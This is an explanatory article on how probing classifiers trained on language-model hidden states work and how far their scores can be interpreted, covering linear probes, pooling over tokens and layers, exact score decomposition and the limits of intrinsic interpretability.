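# Interpreting probing classifiers trained on language-model hidden states

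## What a probe is and the three claims it can support

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small model that researchers train to predict a property of a text from a language model's internal activations. The property may be grammatical, such as a word's part of speech, or concern the whole text, such as whether a film review is positive. The language model's weights stay frozen while the probe learns. Since the probe receives only the activations, not the words, its success is some evidence about what information those activations contain.

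Some researchers use a probe to study the language model, while others just want a classifier that takes little compute and care little how the model works. In both cases, someone will eventually ask why the probe gave a particular answer. That question is easy to confuse with two others: whether the activations contain the property the probe predicts, and whether the language model uses it.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

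A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass the tokens through a stack of layers of the same design. Given the review "The acting was superb, but the plot dragged.", the model first looks up each token's embedding, which is a vector (a list of numbers), in a table. Each layer in turn then revises every token's vector. A token's hidden state at a given layer is its vector after that layer. All hidden states in a model have the same length, which is 896 numbers in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, and 4,096 in Meta's Llama-2-7B.

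The layers revise by adding. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for looking inside language models, write one layer's work as two steps (leaving out some rescaling):

x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

The attention block brings in information from other tokens, so the vector at "dragged" can reflect that the plot is what dragged. The feed-forward block then works on each token separately. Both blocks only add to the vector, so a hidden state is the original embedding plus everything the blocks have added so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, a picture that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) developed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's hidden state into its output, a probability for every possible next token.

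In these models, each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it. The hidden state at "superb" therefore cannot reflect the later complaint about the plot, but the hidden state at the closing full stop can.

Inside the feed-forward block, the model multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix and applies a non-linear function, which gives another, usually longer, vector. Each coordinate of that vector is a neuron. The block multiplies each neuron's activation by a fixed vector for that neuron and adds the result to the residual stream. Because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, some researchers prefer sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions. "Activations" is the general word for all these internal numbers, including hidden states and neuron values.

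### A linear probe, worked by hand

A linear probe has one weight for each coordinate of the hidden state, plus a constant, the bias. For a hidden state h, weights w and bias b,

score = w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

and the sigmoid function turns the score into a probability between 0 and 1:

p(positive) = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A score above zero gives a probability above one half, and the probe labels the review positive.

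This invented example uses only three coordinates to show the arithmetic. Suppose training produced the weights 0.8, −1.2 and 0.3 and a bias of 0.2, and the full stop at the end of the review about the superb acting has the hidden state (2.0, 0.5, −1.0).

| Coordinate | Weight | Activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 2 | −1.2 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 0.3 | −1.0 | −0.3 |
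| Bias | | | 0.2 |
| Score | | | 0.9 |

The probability is 0.71, so the label is positive, and the contributions and bias account for the whole score. A harsher review has the hidden state (−0.5, 1.0, −1.0). Its contributions are −0.4, −1.2 and −0.3, which with the bias give a score of −1.7 and a probability of 0.15. The two scores differ by 2.6, of which coordinate 1 supplies 2.0 and coordinate 2 supplies 0.6. Coordinate 3 contributes −0.3 to both reviews, so it is part of each score but not of the difference between them. So even here, explaining what made up a score is different from explaining why one review scored higher than the other.

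To find the weights, a researcher runs the frozen model over a few thousand labelled reviews, stores the hidden states, and searches for the w and b that make the correct labels most probable. This is usually done by minimising the cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the probe gives the correct label. If both reviews above were positive, −log p would be 0.34 for the first and 1.87 for the second.

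With thousands of coordinates, a probe can fit chance patterns in its training set, and adding a penalty on the weights to the training loss reduces this overfitting. An L2 penalty is a multiple of the sum of squared weights, and it shrinks them all. An L1 penalty is a multiple of the sum of their absolute values, and it sets many of them to exactly zero, which leaves a short list of coordinates. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) points out, drawing on older work in statistics, that when coordinates rise and fall together, which of them an L1 penalty keeps is arbitrary, so the list is less reliable than it looks.

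Researchers report a probe's success as accuracy or as AUROC, which is the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. The two measures can disagree, as they did in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026), which trained L2-penalised probes to sort tweets into positive and negative from the hidden states of Qwen2.5-0.5B. With the full hidden state, averaged over the tweet's tokens, the probe reached 91.7% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.974. Probes given only the hidden state's projections onto a few random directions had an accuracy of just 53% but an AUROC of 0.740. Their scores ranked the tweets moderately well, but the cutoff between the classes was in the wrong place.

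### Where probing came from

The name "probe" comes from work on image recognition. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) studied what each layer of a deep network contributes by training a separate linear classifier on each layer's activations to predict the image's class. They compared the probes to thermometers placed throughout the network, and they kept the probes' training from changing the network itself. Training a linear probe is a convex problem, with no local minima worse than the best solution, so they could treat a probe's error as reflecting the layer more than the luck of the training run. In the image-recognition network ResNet-50, the error fell almost without interruption from 99% at the input to 31% at the last layer they probed.

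That result is a little strange, because a layer cannot add information about the image. By the data processing inequality, if Z depends on X only through Y, then Z shares no more information with X than Y does. Alain and Bengio argued that the later layers put the information into a form that a linear classifier can use. They compared a photograph of a lion with the raw bytes of an image file. The bytes hold more information, but a person can recognize the lion only from the photograph. A probe therefore measures how easily a
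 particular kind of classifier can extract a property from a layer.

Language researchers had been doing much the same thing. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the practice in that field to two studies from 2015 that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. Others soon probed the hidden states of translation systems. They wanted to make these vectors easier to understand by testing for one simple property at a time. Belinkov wrote the review because researchers were drawing conclusions that the method did not support. They took a high score to show the "quality" or "readability" of a representation, often without defining either term, and sometimes took it to show how the model did its job. The review discusses safeguards such as control tasks, which check whether a probe has merely memorised its labels. Its main and more fundamental objection is that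 the procedure does not show whether the model uses what the probe found. The experimenter trains the language model on one task, collects its activations, and trains the probe on another task, and the original task plays no further part.

### Three claims about one label

Suppose that a sentiment probe on a middle layer labels the review about the superb acting positive.

The *probe claim* explains why the probe assigned that label. The score was 0.9, and most of the positive contribution came from coordinate 1. The evidence is the probe's own arithmetic, which is exact for a linear probe.

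The *content claim* is that the activations at that layer contain sentiment. The evidence is the probe's success on reviews outside its training set. "Decodable" is a more careful word than "contain", and it means that a probe of a stated kind can predict the property from the activations. The kind of probe matters because a powerful enough one could also predict sentiment from the plain text of the review. A linear probe's failure does not show that sentiment is absent, because a more powerful probe might still decode it.

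The *use claim* is that the language model uses sentiment in producing its output. If it does, changing the sentiment information inside the running model should change what the model writes. Ablation removes something from the activations while the model runs, for example the part of each hidden state that lies along the probe's direction v, which is w scaled to length one:

h_new = h − (v·h)v

Interchange replaces that part with the same part from another input:

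h_new = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base)v

In the worked example, ablation changes the probe's score to 0.2, the bias alone, for every review. Interchange with the harsher review changes the score from 0.9 to −1.7. Both results follow from the algebra, whatever the language model does, so evidence that the model uses the information has to come from its output, not from a change in the probe's score.

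The probe claim can be true when the content claim is false. An example is a probe that reads the embedding of the closing full stop, before the first layer. In most modern models, as Zhang and colleagues explain, information about a token's position enters inside the attention blocks and not at the embedding, so the full stop starts with the same vector in every review. The probe therefore gives every review the same score. Breaking that score down by coordinate, as in the table, gives a complete and correct explanation of it, although the vector holds no information about sentiment. If 80% of the test reviews are positive and the probe always answers "positive", its accuracy will be 80%, but its AUROC will be 0.5.

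Real failures are harder to spot. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, studied classifiers that take text as input rather than a language model's activations. They had people rewrite documents to reverse the label while changing as little else as possible. Sentiment classifiers trained on the originals failed on the rewritten versions and were sensitive to cues such as mentions of a film's genre. A probe can go wrong in the same way. If horror films got bad reviews in the training set, coordinate 2 in the worked example might track horror. The −0.6 would still describe the score accurately, but calling it "negative sentiment" would be a mistake. *Probing the Probes* (2025) treats this as confirmation bias, since the person who picked the concept in advance tends to assume that the probe has captured it.

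The content claim can in turn be true when the use claim is false. For example, a model might read a review in English followed by either "Is this review positive?" or "What language is this review in?" It needs the review's sentiment to answer the first question but not the second. The hidden states over the review are the same in both cases, because tokens can't attend to later ones, so no probe on those states can distinguish the two cases, however accurate it is.

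Even on sentiment, a model's answers can be much less accurate than a probe trained on its hidden states. In *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) asked the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to classify the sentiment of sentences from film reviews, and it was right 72.1% of the time. The best of the many probes they tried, a non-linear one at layer 10, was right 94.5% of the time. Some of that gap may come from trouble with the form of the answer, since the model's accuracy fell to about 50% when they asked it to reason step by step first. In the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the gap was much smaller, at 93.4% against 96.1%.

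There is good evidence that some models use sentiment. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) took film reviews that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly and ablated a sentiment direction at every layer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%, while ablating random directions changed it by less than one percentage point. However, they had found the sentiment direction by searching for one that changed the model's output, and an ordinary probe may find a different one.

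A model can therefore use a property without using the direction that a particular probe has found for it. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show that Llama-2-7B uses people's birth years, but not along the direction of the probe that decodes them most accurately. They trained linear probes to predict a named person's birth year, then interchanged two people's hidden states along the probe's direction and checked whether the decade that the model predicted moved towards the other person's. An unpenalised probe fitted the training data best, with a squared error of 0.067 against 0.251 for a heavily L2-penalised one. But interchange along the unpenalised probe's direction left the predicted decade as far from the target as no intervention did, with an average squared error of 13.7. Interchange along the penalised probe's direction reduced the error to 7.1, close to the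 6.4 that they got by searching directly for a direction that moves the output. Emneby and colleagues call a probe intervention-faithful to the extent that shifting the hidden state along its direction changes the output as a change in the probed quantity should.

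## Building a classifier from many layers and tokens

The probe in the worked example read a single hidden state, the one at the full stop after one layer. Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, produces 29 hidden states per token (counting the embedding), each made up of 3,072 numbers. For a prompt of 100 tokens, that is about 8.9 million numbers. A linear probe with a weight for each of them would have far more weights than an ordinary training set has examples, and it would work only on prompts of exactly 100 tokens. To use more than one hidden state, one therefore has to aggregate them, which means combining them into one input of fixed size.

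*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) writes such probes in a general form,

score = g(φ(X))

where X holds the activations at every token, φ pools them, and g is a readout, usually linear. Most of the designs below keep g linear and differ in φ. That choice affects accuracy, and it also decides how much of the score anyone can later trace back to particular tokens, layers and neurons.

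### Selecting neurons layer by layer

In *SPIN*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2023) presented an early design that used all the layers. The usual way to classify text with a frozen model was to train a linear classifier, or head, on the last layer's hidden state. They wanted to use the earlier layers too, without giving the head too many irrelevant neurons.

They first pool each layer over its tokens. Write h_ltj for the activation of neuron j at token t in layer l, and T for the number of tokens. With mean pooling, the layer's summary is

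x_lj = (1/T) Σ_t h_ltj

The method also allows the maximum over tokens, or the first or last token alone, and the activations can be either hidden states or the neurons inside the feed-forward block. Jiao and colleagues then train a separate L1-penalised probe on each layer and turn the sizes of its weights, w_lj, into shares of the layer's total,

share_lj = |w_lj| / Σ_k |w_lk|

and keep the neurons with the largest shares until the shares add up to a threshold η. The weights in the earlier example were 0.8, −1.2 and 0.3, so their shares are 0.35, 0.52 and 0.13. A threshold of 0.5 keeps only coordinate 2, and a threshold of 0.8 keeps coordinates 2 and 1. Every layer has to fill the same quota, however badly its own probe classifies.

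The last step joins the kept neurons from all layers into one long vector and trains a new linear head on it:

score = b + Σ_l Σ_(j kept) u_lj x_lj

The weights u are new. The layer probes' own weights only served to choose the neurons.

Jiao and colleagues tested the method on variants of BERT, GPT-2 and T5, and on Llama 2. These are accuracies on IMDb, a set of film reviews, in per cent:

| Model | Head on the final layer | SPIN |
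|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 86.95 | 89.78 |
| GPT2-XL | 91.86 | 94.92 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 90.50 | 96.12 |
| Llama-2-13B | 94.55 | 96.06 |

The best of these is close to the 96.21% that other researchers reached by fine-tuning a model on the task. SPIN also improved results on EDOS, a dataset of online posts labelled as sexist or not. With GPT2-XL, it raised the F1 score, averaged over the two classes, from 72.56 to 76.79. F1 combines precision, the share of posts assigned to a class that belong to it, with recall, the share of posts in a class that the classifier finds.

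The two columns differ in more than the number of layers, so the whole improvement can't be credited to using many layers. For GPT2-XL, the baseline uses the final layer's hidden state at the last token. The SPIN result uses feed-forward neurons averaged over all tokens, a setting that Jiao and colleagues found by searching over the options. Their best reported result with selected neurons from a single layer is 94.12%, so about three quarters of the gain over the baseline came without combining layers. The later layers also added little, since the method reached 94.73% with only the first 60% of the layers.

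The selection step matters more, at least when the head uses few neurons. With one selected neuron from each of GPT2-XL's 48 layers, the head was 93.71% accurate, compared with 69.90% with one random neuron per layer. With 100 neurons per layer, the gap shrank, with 94.63% accuracy for selected neurons and 90.98% for random ones. Sentiment is evidently spread over many neurons, so the selected ones are sufficient for the task but not necessary.

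### Tokens first, layers second

In SPIN, the head's input grows with the number of layers. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (Meyoyan and Del Corro, 2026) compresses the layers as well. Companies that serve a language model often run a second model to screen the prompts, and Meyoyan and Del Corro wanted to avoid most of that expense by using a probe on the first model's hidden states instead.

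In each layer, their probe uses an aggregator to turn the hidden states of all tokens into one summary vector. Another aggregator then merges the 29 summaries into a single vector of 3,072 numbers, which a linear head classifies. Because the head receives only this merged vector, it can't weight a coordinate differently in layer 5 than in layer 20, unlike SPIN.

They tried three kinds of aggregator, using the same kind in both stages. Direct pooling takes the mean or maximum of each coordinate. The scoring attention gate takes a weighted average instead, with weights that it computes from the vectors themselves:

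s_i = tanh(q·x_i)

a_i = e^(s_i) / Σ_k e^(s_k)

summary = Σ_i a_i x_i

Here x_i is a token's hidden state in the first stage and a layer's summary in the second, and q is a learned vector. The middle line is the softmax function, which produces positive weights that add up to 1. Because tanh keeps every s_i between −1 and 1, no token or layer can have more than e², or about 7.4, times the weight of another. This limits any one of 29 layers to 21% of the total weight and any one token in a 100-token prompt to 7%, so the gate can give some tokens more weight than others but can't pick out a single token.

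The third kind is multi-head self-attention, the operation inside the language model's own attention blocks. It gives each token a new vector, a weighted average over all the tokens. Several heads (unrelated to the classifier head) do this in parallel, each with its own weights. Meyoyan and Del Corro shrink the vectors to 96 numbers inside this step, expand them again, and pool the results.

The three methods differ in how many parameters they train. Direct pooling trains only the linear head. The gate adds one vector q for each of the 29 layers and one more for the second stage, or about 92,000 parameters. Self-attention adds four 3,072-by-96 matrices in each of the same 30 places, or about 35 million parameters. The ToxicChat columns below give F1 on prompts that real users typed to chatbots, first for probes trained on ToxicChat and then for probes trained on another safety dataset, WildGuardMix.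 The Emotion and IMDb columns give accuracy. The language model is Llama-3.2-3B throughout.

| Aggregator | Added parameters | ToxicChat | ToxicChat, trained elsewhere | Emotion | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct pooling | 0.003 million | 73.5 | 53.3 | 69.2 | 94.1 |
| Scoring gate | 0.10 million | 80.5 | 64.8 | 84.6 | 95.1 |
| Self-attention | 35 million | 84.5 | 72.9 | 87.7 | 95.2 |

The order on ToxicChat was the same with two other language models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The choice of aggregator hardly matters for film reviews, but on Emotion, which has several classes, the gate scores 15 points higher than pooling.

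Meyoyan and Del Corro attribute the gains mainly to where the probe reads rather than to its size. Their ToxicChat results support this, since changing the self-attention version's size between 18 million and 283 million parameters had no consistent effect. But even the smallest version had about 180 times as many parameters as the gate. All three aggregators also read every token and every layer, so their ranking can't show how much the extra layers contribute.

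### Scoring each token

Many other probes read one layer and differ only in what they do with the tokens. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, fit most of them into a common scheme. A probe optionally transforms each token's hidden state, multiplies the result by one or more weight vectors to get token scores, and aggregates those scores into a single number. The simplest case has no transformation, one weight vector and a plain average. Because the readout is linear, averaging the token scores gives the same result as scoring the average hidden state. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this to draw heatmaps of the score over a text.

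An attention probe has two learned vectors for each head. The query q sets how much weight a token gets, and the value vector v sets the token's score:

a_t = e^(q·h_t) / Σ_k e^(q·h_k)

score = b + Σ_t a_t (v·h_t)

There is no tanh here, so nearly all the weight can fall on one token. The idea is older than language-model probes, and *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (2018) used it to classify sets of items that share one label. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, extended the single-head attention probe to several heads and added a learned term for position, so that a head can give more weight to the start or the end of a text.

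Whether combining tokens helps depends on the data. EleutherAI trained probes on two small Gemma models from Google. On one collection of datasets, mean pooling generally beat the last token, and probes with eight attention heads mostly beat mean pooling. On another collection, the last token beat the mean, and eight heads were not clearly better than the last token. The second result is a little surprising, because an attention probe with a strong enough position term becomes a last-token probe and so could have matched the last token everywhere. The shortfall must come from training.

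In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared six aggregators on one layer of Llama-3.3-70B for recognising conversations in which serious harm was possible. Attention performed best overall, but only slightly better than the mean, and the last token performed consistently badly. They suggest that the signs that a conversation is high-stakes are often spread throughout it.

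*PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) is the widest comparison, testing 19 pooling rules on 17 concepts in three language models. The best rule, which pools over windows of tokens, had an average AUROC of 0.780, against 0.764 for the last token. Many concepts were so easy or so hard that pooling made little difference, but on the six of medium difficulty, the gap was 0.042 to 0.113. Reading only the first token was among the worst rules, as one would expect in models where the first token can't attend to later ones.

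Changing the token-pooling rule after training is riskier. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) took directions fitted at the last token, used them to score every token, and kept the maximum score, which lowered AUROC in every case. A direction that separates the classes at the end of a text may work poorly on tokens in the middle.

Length is a more serious problem. Kramár and colleagues wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, including requests buried in prompts of around 900,000 tokens, but training on such long prompts cost 22 times as much. They therefore trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on long ones:

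| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean of tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Attention in a sliding window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Averages fail on long prompts because they dilute the signal from a few harmful tokens. If 100 tokens in a 900,000-token prompt are harmful, a mean gives them about one nine-thousandth of the weight. Attention can give them half the weight only if q·h is about 9.1 higher at those tokens than elsewhere. With 100 harmful tokens in a 1,000-token prompt, a difference of 2.2 would be enough. MultiMax avoids the dilution by summing each head's highest token score. But it is more likely to pick up a stray high score in a long harmless prompt than in a short one. The sliding-window probe computes an attention-weighted average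 over every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest.

### Which scores split exactly

Someone who sees a review's score may ask how much of it came from the word "dragged", from layer 12, or from one neuron. These questions have exact answers if the score is a sum of terms that each belong to one token, one layer and one neuron. With mean pooling and a linear head, it is:

score = b + Σ_l Σ_t Σ_j (w_lj h_ltj / T)

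Adding up all the terms for one token, layer or neuron gives its contribution. SPIN with mean pooling has this form, with a weight of zero for every neuron it dropped. The direct-pooling probe of Meyoyan and Del Corro also has this form when both stages use means, but w_lj is then the same in every layer.

The score splits into separate terms, but the probability doesn't, because the sigmoid isn't linear. Each token's term is computed from the hidden state at that token, which can also carry information from other tokens, so a large negative term at "dragged" may be partly due to "plot".

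A non-linear step can prevent the score from being split exactly, depending on where the step comes. Javed, Juyal and colleagues addressed this problem in *Additive MIL* for pathology models, which classify a huge image of tissue from thousands of small patches. The standard design added up the patches' vectors and then applied a small neural network, so the output could not be divided exactly among the patches. They instead applied the network to each patch and then added up the outputs, which made the prediction a sum of patch contributions with no loss of accuracy. Some of the probes that Kramár and colleagues compare similarly run each token through a small network and then average the results, so their scores split exactly by token but not by neuron.

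An invented example with one layer and no bias illustrates the other aggregators. In it, the hidden states at "superb", "plot" and "dragged" have scores of 3, 0 and −2.

| Aggregation | Weights on the three tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Highest token score | 1, 0, 0 | 3.0 |
| Last token | 0, 0, 1 | −2.0 |
| Attention | 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.7 |

"Max pooling" can mean keeping only the highest token score. The probe's score then comes from a single token and can be divided exactly among that token's neurons. This division is correct but can mislead. Suppose "superb" scores 3.0 and another phrase in the review scores 2.9. The other phrase's contribution would be zero, even though deleting "superb" would lower the score by only 0.1.

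The second kind takes the maximum separately for each neuron, as SPIN can and as some probes on sparse-autoencoder latents do:

score = b + Σ_l Σ_j w_lj max_t(h_ltj)

The classifier's score splits exactly by layer and neuron. Each neuron's term comes from the token where that neuron was most active, which can differ between neurons. Suppose two tokens have the activations (2, 0) and (0, 2), and both weights are 1. Each token alone would score 2, but taking each neuron's maximum gives the pooled vector (2, 2), which scores 4 and matches neither token. Jiao and colleagues colour the words of a review by applying such a classifier to one token at a time. For the same reason, these token scores need not sum or average to the review's score.

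With an attention probe, the score is

score = b + Σ_t Σ_j a_t v_j h_tj

which looks like the formula for the mean with a_t in place of 1/T. For any one text, the terms do add up exactly. In the example, "superb" contributes 1.5, "plot" 0 and "dragged" −0.8. But 1/T depends only on the length of the text, whereas a_t depends on the hidden states at every token. Suppose that the hidden state at "plot" changes in such a way that its attention weight rises from 0.1 to 0.4 while its own score stays at 0. The other two weights shrink to 0.33 and 0.27, and the total falls from 0.70 to 0.47. The contribution of "plot" is zero both before and after, although "plot" caused the whole drop.

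Calculus shows what the contributions leave out. If S is the score without the bias, its gradient with respect to the hidden state at token t is

a_t v + a_t (v·h_t − S) q

The first term is the effect on the token's own score, which the contributions reflect. The second is the effect of shifting attention towards the token, which the contributions do not reflect. Mean pooling has no second term.

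So the contributions take the attention weights as given and don't explain why the probe chose those tokens. That question has an exact answer of its own, at least for two tokens at a time:

log(a_t / a_k) = q·h_t − q·h_k

The right-hand side is a sum over neurons, so one can calculate which neurons gave "superb" more weight than "plot". This requires a second explanation, with q in place of v, and the neurons that matter in one explanation may not matter in the other. In Meyoyan and Del Corro's gate, the tanh makes this relation nonlinear, so the split over neurons is no longer exact.

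People often display the attention weights without the contributions. As Javed and colleagues point out, the weights have no sign. "Dragged" contributes −0.8, but its weight of 0.4 looks like support for a positive label. There is also an older dispute about whether attention weights explain anything. *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) reported that in recurrent networks, an older type of language model, one could often shuffle the weights at random with little effect on the output. Here, too, weights of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 would give the same score of 0.7. *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) replied that on some datasets frozen weights work as well as learned ones, so shuffling them there proves little. The reply seems right for attention probes in one respect, because the probe would never compute those alternative weights from these hidden states. The actual weights are part of how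 the probe computed the score, even though other weights could give the same result.

Using several attention heads changes the algebra very little. If we again take the attention weights as given, the score in EleutherAI's probe is a sum over heads as well as tokens and neurons. A token's total contribution can then be small because the contributions from two heads nearly cancel.

The self-attention aggregator of Meyoyan and Del Corro is harder to follow because every token has its own set of weights over all the others. If the final pooling is a mean, everything except the attention weights is linear, so the score is still an exact sum of token, layer and neuron terms once those weights are fixed. But for a prompt of 100 tokens and eight heads per layer, there are about 2.3 million attention weights to fix, and the probe recomputes them for each prompt.

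## When a probe is interpretable in itself

The scores of some probes split exactly into terms for each token, layer and neuron. Some researchers regard these probes as intrinsically interpretable, meaning a person can understand the classifier from its form and inputs, without a second method to explain it.

Jiao and colleagues describe SPIN as interpretable in itself, calling it a "white-box approach". Anyone can look up the probe weight that led SPIN to keep a particular neuron. SPIN then passes the selected activations to its linear head without mixing them, so whatever a neuron encodes in the language model reaches the classifier unchanged. They accept that a more elaborate head might be more accurate, but they kept the simple one partly for interpretability.

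*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives a well-known general argument for classifiers of this kind. An explanation of a black box is usually a second model that imitates the first. It can't match the black box everywhere, since otherwise one could use it instead. It may also reach the same answers for different reasons. For example, a model might predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again using only age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data, so an explanation that mentions only race could match the model's predictions well and still be wrong about how the model works. An interpretable model avoids this problem because its explanation is its own computation. Rudin also argues that such a model doesn't have to be less accurate. COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts, needs more than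 130 factors, but three rules about age, sex and past offences predict arrests about as well.

A linear probe has the first of these advantages, since its table of contributions is always an accurate description of how it calculates its output. But Rudin's claim about accuracy mainly concerns data with "naturally meaningful features", such as a person's age, and the coordinates of a hidden state are not obviously meaningful in this way.

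### Three tests of transparency

Lipton (2016) complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that people often call a model interpretable without saying what they mean. He distinguished three properties that researchers still use to classify models, for example in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026). A model is *simulatable* if a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if every input, weight and step has an intuitive meaning. It is *algorithmically transparent* if we understand how its training procedure behaves, for instance well enough to prove that it reaches a unique solution.

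The table shows the results of these tests for a linear probe on one layer of Llama-3.2-3B, the version of SPIN that keeps one neuron from each of GPT2-XL's 48 layers, and the self-attention probe of Meyoyan and Del Corro. The times assume that a person already has the activations and takes ten seconds to use each weight once.

| | Linear probe | 48-neuron SPIN | Self-attention probe |
|---|---|---|---|
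| Weights | 3,072 | 48 | 35 million |
| Time by hand | 8.5 hours | 8 minutes | 11 years |
| Inputs with known meanings | No | No | No |
| Unique best solution in training | Yes, with an L2 penalty | For the final head, once the neurons are chosen | No guarantee |

The self-attention probe would actually take far longer, because it reuses most of its weights at every token. Only the 48-neuron classifier is practical for a person to simulate. Even then, if Rudin is right that people can handle at most about seven things at once, give or take two, nobody could keep all 48 contributions in mind. SPIN's most accurate version for GPT2-XL is also much bigger, keeping about 3% of the neurons in each layer, or roughly 9,000 in all, for a gain of about one percentage point in accuracy.

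A person can't apply even the small 48-neuron classifier using only the text of a review, because its inputs come from running GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. By contrast, a person who knows a prisoner's age and record can apply Rudin's three rules directly.

The training of both linear classifiers is fairly well understood. But Jiao and colleagues choose SPIN's pooling rule, penalty and threshold by searching over combinations, so the set of neurons depends on more than one convex problem. Meyoyan and Del Corro tried about 100 configurations per dataset, and there is no proof that training the self-attention probe finds the best weights for any of them.

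All three probes fail the decomposability test. Lipton notes that this test rules out models with anonymous features, and the coordinates of a hidden state have numbers instead of names. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) counts a model as simulatable only if it is also decomposable, so by that standard the 48-neuron classifier fails both tests. A linear probe on a full hidden state has both of the problems that led Lipton to conclude that linear models are not automatically more interpretable than deep networks. It has too many inputs to be simulatable, and its inputs are too heavily engineered to be decomposable.

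### Neurons with several meanings

One could try to name a probe's inputs by looking at what activates them. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) did this for BERT, an older language model, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, and found that the names depended on which texts they used. They took the final hidden state of the special token that BERT places before each sentence, picked one of its 768 coordinates, and collected the sentences that activated that coordinate most.

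For coordinate 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora were questions about what various songs mean. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with dates and described events, and those from novels described people taking out objects, such as a business card from a pocket. Anyone who looked at only one of these datasets would have had a clear and confident interpretation of the coordinate.

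Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both annotators found a pattern for 80% of the coordinates, compared with 14% of the random sets. But they also found one for 82% of random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all the coordinates. Each coordinate had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets.

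Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute much of this to the geometry of the activation space. Each dataset occupies its own region, and similar sentences lie close together within it. The sentences furthest along almost any direction are therefore likely to resemble each other, and which sentences those are depends on the dataset. Some patterns held more widely. A word's frequency rose or fell steadily with a coordinate's activation in the novels for 27% of the word–coordinate pairs they checked, and in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages for 7.4%.

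These results concern coordinates of a hidden state, whereas SPIN's best results mostly use neurons inside the feed-forward blocks, so the exact figures may not carry over. Still, they show a gap in the argument that SPIN leaves its neurons unchanged, because an activation can be copied faithfully into a classifier without anyone knowing what it means.

If a probe will be used only on film reviews, a neuron's name may be good enough if it is accurate for those reviews. A neuron that tracks praise in them could help explain the probe's scores, even if it tracks something else in novels. The name becomes misleading when the probe is used on other kinds of text, and people often want an explanation then because the probe has started to make strange mistakes.

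The case for intrinsic interpretability is weaker when a probe's inputs have to be named from their top-activating sentences. Each name is an after-the-fact explanation of part of a black box, with the risks that Rudin describes, so the probe still depends on that kind of explanation.

### Giving the classifier named inputs

A defender of intrinsic interpretability can reply that the inputs can be named concepts. In a concept bottleneck model, one part predicts scores for concepts that people have chosen and named, and a second part predicts the label from those scores alone. For the review about the superb acting, "praises the acting" might have a score of 2.0 and a weight of 0.9, and "plot drags" a score of 1.5 and a weight of −0.6. The total is 0.9, as in the worked example, but a reader can now understand what the contributions of 1.8 and −0.9 represent.

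In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built such models for images. One graded arthritis in knee X-rays from 10 clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, and another identified 200 species of birds from 112 attributes, such as wing colour. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image can correct that concept's score and get a new prediction. The bottleneck models did slightly better than a standard network on X-rays but worse on birds. The standard network misidentified 17.5% of the birds, compared with 19.9% for a bottleneck model that learned the concepts and the species together and about 24% for models that learned them separately.

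Linear probes trained to find the concepts in the standard bird network were wrong about 9.3% of the attributes, compared with 3.1 to 3.4% for the bottleneck models. Getting accurate named inputs may therefore require retraining the network, and the explanation then applies to the retrained network.

If the language model stays frozen and every step is linear, a bottleneck adds names but no new kind of computation. With concept probes c_k, their biases d_k and final weights u_k,

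score = b + Σ_k u_k (c_k·h + d_k) = (Σ_k u_k c_k)·h + constant

which is an ordinary linear probe with the weights Σ_k u_k c_k. The explanation is an improvement only if each c_k·h measures the concept in its name and little else.

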